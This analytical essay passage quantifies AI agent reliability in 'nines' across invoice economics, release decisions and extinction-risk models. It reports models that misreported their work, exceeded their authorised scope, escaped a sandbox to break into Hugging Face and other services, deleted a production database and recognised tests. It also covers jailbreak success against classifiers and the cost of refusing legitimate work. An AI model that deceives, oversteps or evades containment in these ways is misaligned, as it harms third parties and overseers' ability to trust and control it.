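Other strong models are closer to Ord's prediction. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted curves to METR's data on individual runs. On the original suite, the curves imply a ratio of 1/3.7 for o3 and 1/3.5 for GPT-5. METR (2026) has since re-estimated 14 models on a revised suite, so the old and new horizons are not directly comparable. On the revised suite, Zhao's fits give a ratio of 1/4 or smaller for nine of the ten strongest models. The half-life model therefore seems to overstate the length of task that most recent agents can complete with an 80% success rate, though usually by less than the Opus 4.5 figures suggest.

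### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Ord pointed out in a footnote that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time. Averaging over tasks that differ in this way would change the shape of the curve even if the agent had a constant failure rate on each task.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on the 70% of tasks that are easy for it and 20 minutes on the 30% that are hard. On tasks that take a person 27 minutes, it succeeds at 97% of the easy ones and 39% of the hard ones, for an average of 80%. On tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, it succeeds at 72% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. Both averages match METR's figures for Opus 4.5.

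The 80% horizon is more than three hours for the easy tasks alone and about six minutes for the hard ones, so the average is a poor guide to either group. A company that uses an agent for one kind of task needs to know which group that task belongs to.

Higher success rates are even harder to estimate. The log-logistic curve in the table below is the type that METR fits, and the Weibull is a standard curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. Every curve except the half-life model matches METR's figures for Opus 4.5 at both 50% and 80% success.

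| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Mixture of easy and hard tasks | 27 minutes | 54 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

The longest and shortest 99% horizons differ by a factor of 100. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, 2026) compares the Weibull and log-logistic curves fitted to all of METR's data and finds that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. It calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

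Ord also dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in that essay. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that every model's failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on. Zhao objects that the curves can't show this. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same log-logistic curve could come from tasks of unequal difficulty with constant failure rates, or from tasks on which the failure rate rises.

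Running an agent several times on the same task helps test whether its failure rate is constant. If it is, the agent is as likely to succeed twice at a 30-minute task as once at an equally difficult 60-minute task. The horizon for four successes in four runs should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for one success in one run. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that found it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

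Agents therefore tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, like the untrained workers in Tao's example. Retrying adds fewer nines than it would if the failures were independent, but a few trial runs on a particular task are a better guide to how the agent will perform on it.

Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and some evidence that failure rates rise for the five strongest models on the original suite. Early mistakes may cause later ones, or difficulty may grow faster than the time people need. The evidence for a rise is fragile, because on the revised suite it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. It also depends on the assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm.

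### When unattended use pays

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, write the net value of giving a task to an agent as the expected value of success, minus the expected cost of failure, minus the costs of time, oversight and switching between programs. Take an agent that processes supplier invoices, each of which would take a clerk half an hour. A correct invoice saves $20 in wages, a wrong one costs $500 to put right, and the agent costs $1 to run. A person can check the result for $5. Leaving out the cost of switching programs, the value per invoice at reliability R is

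Unattended: 20R − 500(1 − R) − 1

Checked: 20R − 5 − 1

The second formula assumes that the checker catches every mistake before it does harm and the clerk then processes the invoice as before.

| Reliability | Value unattended | Value with a check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −$85.00 | $10.00 | Check |
| 90% | −$33.00 | $12.00 | Check |
| 99% | $13.80 | $13.80 | Equal |
| 99.9% | $18.48 | $13.98 | Unattended |
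| 99.99% | $18.95 | $14.00 | Unattended |

Unattended use becomes profitable at 96.3% reliability, but checking every invoice is more profitable until reliability reaches 99%. If a check costs c and a failure costs F, dropping the check saves money once reliability R exceeds 1 − c/F. The number of nines required is log₁₀(F/c). With a $5 check, a $50 failure requires one nine, a $500 failure two and a $5,000 failure three. The value of success doesn't affect this threshold because a success is worth the same with or without the check.

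As with robotaxis, the value of a nine jumps when the person is no longer needed. If the company always makes the better choice, the second nine is worth $1.80 per invoice, the third $4.68 and the fourth $0.47.

An agent that succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, as Opus 4.5 did on METR's suite, would earn $10 per invoice if its work is checked and lose $85 if it isn't. But invoices may be quite different from METR's software tasks. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer visually than for software tasks.

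The company can find out by checking every invoice at first. By the rule of three, 300 correct invoices in a row would show that the agent is at least 99% reliable, and checking them costs $1,500. An agent with 99.9% reliability has a 74% chance of passing this test. If it passes, the company can stop checking and save $4.50 per invoice, which recovers the $1,500 after 333 invoices.

A poor checker lowers the accuracy at which dropping the check saves money, but it doesn't make the agent safer. If the checker catches only half the mistakes, dropping the check saves money once the agent gets 98% of invoices right. If the checker catches a fifth, about the rate at which inexperienced radiologists corrected the AI in the mammogram experiment, the threshold falls to 95%. But at 95% the company loses $7 per invoice with or without the check, so it would do better to keep the clerk.

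A person can also check only some of the steps. In Pal and Bhattacharya's simulation, a strict rule for when the agent hands over to a person required 3.02 human decisions per purchase, and 55.6% of purchases finished without an uncaught mistake. A looser rule required 1.90 decisions and lowered that share to 45.2%. If each decision costs $5, the looser rule saves $5.60 per purchase but causes 10.4 more failures per 100 purchases, so the strict rule is better if a failure costs more than about $54. These success rates are weak evidence about modern agents, because the simulated agent only copied the most common past step, and any departure from what the staff had done counted as a mistake.

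These calculations depend on the average cost of a failure, which a few very expensive failures can dominate. If one in every 1,000 failed invoices costs $5 million instead of $500, the average cost rises to about $5,500 and the threshold for dropping the check rises from 99% to 99.91%. A test of 300 invoices would almost certainly miss a failure that rare.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a success rate leaves out most of what a user needs to know about an agent. The researchers, all at Princeton University, propose 12 metrics in four groups:

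| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions, order of actions and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness (3) | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with faults and formats, with modest gains on rewording |
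| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy and separates successes from failures | Confidence matches accuracy better, but separates successes from failures better on only one benchmark |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does | Fewer violations |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the study used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

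Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. These inconsistent results are somewhat at odds with the 83% agreement between runs in METR's data. METR's suite covers a very wide range of task lengths, so it may contain more tasks that an agent always passes or always fails.

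The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. Including safety would give it an overall score of 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an otherwise identical agent that never causes harm. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so a better score elsewhere can't offset any decline in safety.

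Their safety score still understates differences in severity. It weights a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, so the worst failure counts as only four times as bad as a minor one. In one example they cite, Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to. That could easily cost thousands of times as much as a small billing error.

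The tests are also too small to show many nines. Even if an agent broke no rules in any of the 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks), the rule of three would only show that it breaks them in less than 2.3% of runs, or 1.6 nines. The evidence is weaker than this because repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a narrow range of tasks, and only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

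### Will more capable models fix this?

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how easily users can work around their failures. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its user can keep those tasks away from it, which isn't possible when it fails on different tasks each time. One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident in every answer, but they say that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep devising harder benchmarks as models improve.

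The reply is convincing about comparing agents of equal accuracy, but less so about progress over time. Harder benchmarks make no difference to a company that processes invoices. Some of the metrics also remove the effect of accuracy by design, so a reliability score can stay flat while an agent fails far less often. Robustness to rewording, for example, is accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals. If an agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on the originals and from 45% to 81% on the reworded versions, its robustness score stays at 0.9, but its failure rate on reworded instructions falls from 55% to 19%, a gain of almost half a nine.

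The invoice company's wait depends on which curve is right. In the half-life model, going from 80% to 99% on half-hour tasks requires a 50% horizon about 22 times as long. If horizons double every seven months, that takes two and a half years. On the log-logistic curve that matches Opus 4.5, the same improvement requires a horizon about 240 times as long, which takes more than four and a half years.

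## Releasing or withholding a frontier AI model

The invoice company decides only about its own agent and pays for most of the agent's mistakes, but a developer that releases a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, decides for hundreds of millions of users and can harm people who have never used the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

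### What the tests found

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. Neither report gives a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

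Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. But an agent that keeps trying is more likely to take unauthorised actions. One drawback of adding a nine of reliability in staying within bounds is therefore that the agent leaves more tasks unfinished.

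### The incidents before the decision

OpenAI had good reason to worry about agents that exceed their authority. In July, some of its models were taking a hacking test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to Fortune (2026), they escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) says another was a research prototype that it never intended to release and has since deactivated.

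According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI ran the models without their usual safety guardrails because it expected the sandbox to contain them. That left the sandbox as the main safeguard. Monitoring could have limited the damage, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

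OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the incident. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, were still on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

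On those figures, the agent had about 165 minutes, and 150 of them came after the alarm. Instant detection would have shortened the incident by only 9%. Stopping the run within 15 minutes of the alarm would have shortened it by 82%, which is about three-quarters of a nine if harm grows in proportion to the incident's length.

OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and now trains them without internet access. It had also set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, but no easy way out that would also have hidden them from OpenAI's monitors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber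 Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several more vulnerabilities. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### What holding back cost

OpenAI says that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though neither stopped all of OpenAI's research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, and they had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

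Even a short delay can be expensive for a company as valuable as OpenAI, which was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the delay reduced the company's value by a tenth of a percent, it cost $1.25 billion.

It is unclear how much withholding GPT-6.1 improved safety. OpenAI's published safety assessment, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It reports that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Misleading reports were one of Jain's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. So the delay did not clearly produce a safer model than the one customers already had. It may still have prevented a lot of harm if GPT-6.1 was much worse than both.

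thezvi is more pessimistic and thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave worse in real use.

### The optimum when everyone is at stake

A misreported coding task is a long way from a catastrophe, but many researchers worry that a much more capable model with the same faults could kill everyone. The flat-price formula from the dikes gives an answer for that case too. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each puts L at $80 quadrillion, about 700 times the world's yearly output. If each nine costs $1 billion,

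n* = log₁₀(80,000,000 × 2.303) ≈ 8.3

This is a chance of about 1 in 184 million. The expected loss that remains is about $430 million, or 43 deaths.

The answer is very different if each nine costs more than the last. In the table, the first nine always costs $1 billion. The last column shows the cost of the safeguards plus the remaining expected loss. Releasing the model is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed that total.

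| Cost of each further nine | Optimal nines | Expected deaths remaining | Effect of ten times the stakes | Benefit needed to justify release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 8.3 | 43 | +1.0 nine | $8.7 billion |
| Twice the last | 6.5 | 2,700 | +0.8 | $115 billion |
| 10 times the last | 4.4 | 300,000 | +0.5 | $6 trillion |
| 100 times the last | 3.2 | 5 million | +0.3 | $76 trillion |

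A tenfold error in the stakes moves the optimum by at most one nine, while the choice of cost curve moves it by five. In the bottom row, the optimum leaves a 1 in 1,600 chance of killing everyone, but the last column shows that few models could be worth releasing at that risk.

No current test can confirm anything near eight nines. By the rule of three, confirming 8.3 nines would take about 550 million trials without a failure. Researchers also can't let a real catastrophe happen in a trial, so they have to test for milder misbehaviour and guess how it relates to one.

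OpenAI's largest published test of this kind used more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 0.3 of a nine. Even with no flags, a test of that size would show only 4.3 nines per task.

Safety tests can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

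### What the 8.3 depends on

The figure of $1 billion per nine is invented. Dutch engineers could measure how much higher a dike had to be for each nine and what a metre of dike cost. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, because developers know roughly what they spend on safety but not how many nines it adds. The first few nines may be cheap, since OpenAI's agents found so many weaknesses in a few weeks. The later ones could require scientific discoveries that more spending can't guarantee.

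The formula also treats the release as a single event. If developers release 100 comparable models over a decade, each with 8.3 nines, the chance that at least one causes the catastrophe is about 1 in 1.8 million, or 6.3 nines. Whether each model then needs more nines depends on whether safeguards carry over from one model to the next. If they do, developers pay for each nine once and it protects against 100 exposures, so the optimum rises to 10.3 nines. If each model needs its own safeguards, the optimum stays at 8.3 and the total risk grows with each release.

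The strangest assumption is that lives can be valued one by one. The $10 million per life comes from what people in a rich country will pay to avoid small risks to themselves. But the total is 700 years of the world's output, which nobody could pay, and most people are poorer than Americans. Using the British figure of $2.9 million lowers the optimum to 7.7 nines. However, the total leaves out future generations, the end of human culture, and the impossibility of learning from the mistake. Multiplying the loss by 100 to cover these adds two nines. If each additional nine costs the same, these disagreements matter little, because every plausible optimum is far more nines than anyone can demonstrate.

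### Jones's model of growth against risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from a different choice, in which society can't buy nines at all and can only keep using a dangerous technology or stop. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but also brings a yearly chance δ of human extinction. If society uses AI for T years and then stops for good, expected welfare is

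e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving, and u is the welfare from the level of consumption reached. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. At 10% annual growth, society should therefore not use AI at all unless the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

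If the risk is 1%, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 it adds a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Nines |
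|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% | 1.6 |

People who value extra consumption as in the first row would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. In the other rows, people stop within five years, because more wealth soon adds little to their well-being and they have more to lose by dying.

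Much higher risks become acceptable if AI also helps people live longer, because then the benefit and the risk are both measured in lives. Suppose people discount the future at 1% a year and AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The discounted length of a life rises from 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years to 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 67 years. People could then accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% and be no worse off, even without any economic growth.

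These risks are far higher than 8.3 nines of safety would allow, mainly because stopping is the only way to reduce them. If society could also buy a nine for $1 billion, it should do that first. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on an effective altruism forum, adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety, and allows for growth from sources other than AI. This other growth weakens the case for accepting high risk because less of the total growth depends on AI. If the economy would grow by 2% without AI, AI adds 8 percentage points rather than 10, and the highest acceptable yearly risk under a rough version of Jones's rule falls from 1.7% to 1.3%.

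### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones has since let society pay for a lower risk. If x is spending per person and δ(x) is the remaining chance of extinction, spending should rise until

−δ′(x) · V = 1

where V is the value of a life. The last dollar spent then buys exactly a dollar's worth of survival, as with the last centimetre of a Dutch dike.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American output per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion a year in the United States, was justified even without placing any value on future generations.

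The investor newsletter klementoninvesting reproduces more of his results. In the basic case, optimal spending is about four times what the US government spends on defence. Halving the assumed risk lowers it to 8.3% of GDP. It is 5.9% if mitigation can remove only 20% of the risk rather than half, and 29.5% if people also value their children and grandchildren. This spending adds little when safety is measured in nines. Halving a 1% risk adds only 0.3 of a nine, but it is worth $50,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million.

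Jones supports the estimate by comparing it with Covid, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison supports spending something, but it also suggests that $10 million per life is too high. At that value, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of GDP in 2020 was only about $2,500 per person, a twelfth as much. If Americans also valued protection from AI at a twelfth of the official $10 million, the flat-price optimum would fall by 1.1 nines.

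Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies it even when counting only the present generation. They think this is a better basis for policy than the value of future generations, which would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today that democratic governments won't impose.

### Whether to wait

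Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea.

The benefits and harms of delaying a model's release can both be counted in lives, so comparing them doesn't require putting a value on a life. Suppose a year's delay leads to a million deaths because new medicines arrive later. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of killing 8 billion people by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. For someone who thinks the risk is around 1%, the delay only has to reduce it to just below 0.9875%. Someone who thinks the risk is already below 1 in 8,000 should reject the delay even if it would eliminate the risk.

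It is difficult to show that a delay reduces the risk at all, since it does so only if researchers use the time to learn or repair something. OpenAI did this during its 11-day pause, when it found and closed real escape routes. A year-long pause without such work would forgo a year of benefits without reducing the risk. In the RAND study of driverless cars, the early cars became safer through use, so delaying their release would also have delayed those safety improvements.

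Another objection to pausing a release is that users may switch to a rival that doesn't pause. Suppose a share m of a company's users would switch to a model that is r times as dangerous per use. The pause lowers total risk only if m·r is below 1. If 60% switch, total risk from the company's users rises by 20% when the rival's model is twice as dangerous and falls by 40% when it is equally safe. OpenAI's customers had an alternative by November, when thezvi reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on a leading index of capabilities. But customers who already have a good model have little reason to leave over a few weeks' wait for an upgrade.

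The formula leaves out the effect on the race between AI companies. A company that slows down may reduce the pressure on its rivals to cut corners, or it may lose influence over the industry. Amodei's proposal for coordination is meant to address this problem, because customers would not move to a more dangerous model if every company paused.

### How the rules define acceptable risk

None of the main rules for releasing frontier AI models sets a maximum probability of catastrophe like the one the FAA sets for aircraft. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to set limits on capabilities. It advises them to base decisions mainly on the capability limits, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable.

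Risk thresholds from other fields are very strict when applied to frontier AI. The US Bureau of Reclamation treats more than 0.001 expected deaths a year from a dam as a reason to reduce the risk. Its guidelines were not written for a loss of 8 billion people, but the same threshold would then correspond to a probability of 1 in 8 trillion a year, or 12.9 nines. Neither this rule nor the one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft accounts for the cost of the nines.

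The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets each developer set its own limit on risk. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. They must not release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Two developers can therefore both comply while accepting quite different probabilities of disaster.

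OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. For such a model, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it sets no numerical limit on the risk that remains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers loss of control, incident reporting and advice from outside experts.

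Like the FAA's severity categories, these levels describe how large a loss could be, but they come without probabilities, so the company judges how likely the loss is. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their commitments depend partly on what competitors do. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is relaxing them, and judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped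 that pledge, and the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The usual defence of such clauses is that one careful company hardly changes the total risk when others are careless. This is a good argument about misuse, because a criminal who can't get help from one model will use another, but it is much weaker for accidents. Suppose two companies each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing control of a model. If one of them adds a nine, the total yearly risk falls from 0.0020 to 0.0011. The world gains only about a quarter of a nine, but the company prevents as much expected harm as it would if the other company didn't exist.

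### Why misuse is hard to count in nines

Jones told Gilson (2026) that he sees two ways AI could kill everyone. A superintelligence outside human control could do it, or a person could use AI to do it. The second risk is especially hard to express in nines because, unlike a storm hitting a dike, people who want to misuse a model look for the cases where its safeguards fail.

If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of harmful requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker's chances are better because they learn from each refusal. A method that works once may also work for anyone who hears about it, which makes it a common-cause failure across all users. Testing the safeguard on 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests would show three nines for random requests, but almost nothing about how well it stops an attacker who chooses requests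 carefully.

A count of nines means little for the safeguards on a frontier model, as Anthropic's experience with constitutional classifiers shows. These are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to beat a demonstration version. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations with it, and four passed all eight levels.

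| What counts as one trial | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-generated attempt | 4.4% | 1.4 |
| A conversation in the public test | About 1 in 75,000 | 4.9 |
| A person in the public test | About 1 in 85 | 1.9 |

The tests had different definitions of success, but the last two rows describe the same four failures. The number of nines per attacker is the most useful for estimating harm. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. If one in 10 million of them wanted to cause mass deaths, there would be 120 attackers. To keep the chance that any get through below 1%, the safeguards would need 4.1 nines per attacker. With the 1.9 nines of the public test, one or two would be expected to get through, though they would still face every other obstacle to their plans.

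Effort may be a better measure of a safeguard's strength than probability. The public test took about 925 hours of work per complete success. That much work would stop most people acting on impulse, but ten determined people could do it in less than three weeks. A safeguard that made success take ten times as long would be an improvement, even though it wouldn't add a fixed number of nines.

Monitoring makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is about 0.2%. With 100 accounts it rises to 18%, so the benefit of monitoring depends largely on checking who the users are.

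Limiting access to a model directly reduces the number of people who could use it in an attack. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers. Going from 1.2 billion users to 1,200 vetted testers cuts that number by a factor of a million, or more if the vetting screens out likely attackers. Limiting access doesn't protect against a model that acts harmfully on its own, since one copy may be enough to cause the harm.

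### What the safeguards cost

Sharma, Tong and colleagues also found that running the model with their classifiers took 23.7% more computation, and that it refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, an increase small enough to be chance. On the computer-generated attempts, the classifiers cut the failure rate from 86% to 4.4%, a gain of 1.3 nines, so each nine took about 18% more computation. A company that spends $10 billion a year running its models would pay about $1.8 billion a year per nine.

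*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later paper from Anthropic, reports a version that needs 40 times less computation than an earlier classifier and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If a service handles a billion harmless requests a day and each wrong refusal costs a user ten cents' worth of time, a refusal rate of 0.38% costs $139 million a year and a rate of 0.05% costs $18 million. A better design made the nines already achieved much cheaper, whereas Google's engineers expected each additional nine to cost far more than the last.

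OpenAI is less specific, saying that monitoring every use of tools by GPT-6 Astra outside the company has a "significant compute cost". It was still able to charge 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra.

Customers probably notice lost function more. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. An interruption near the end of a long job wastes all the work before it, so a false-alarm rate that is harmless in a chat can be a problem for an agent.

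In early tests, GPT-6.2 resisted attempts to get around its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the added refusals limit some legitimate research into security flaws and make the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. The version for everyday chat also refused slightly more legitimate requests in difficult tests, according to Geekweek.

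The lost security work also reduces the benefit of the safeguard. If stricter refusals prevent ten break-ins a year but keep defenders from finding flaws that lead to four others, the net reduction is six break-ins a year. Refusals that look like a small inconvenience can therefore offset 40% of the safeguard's benefit.
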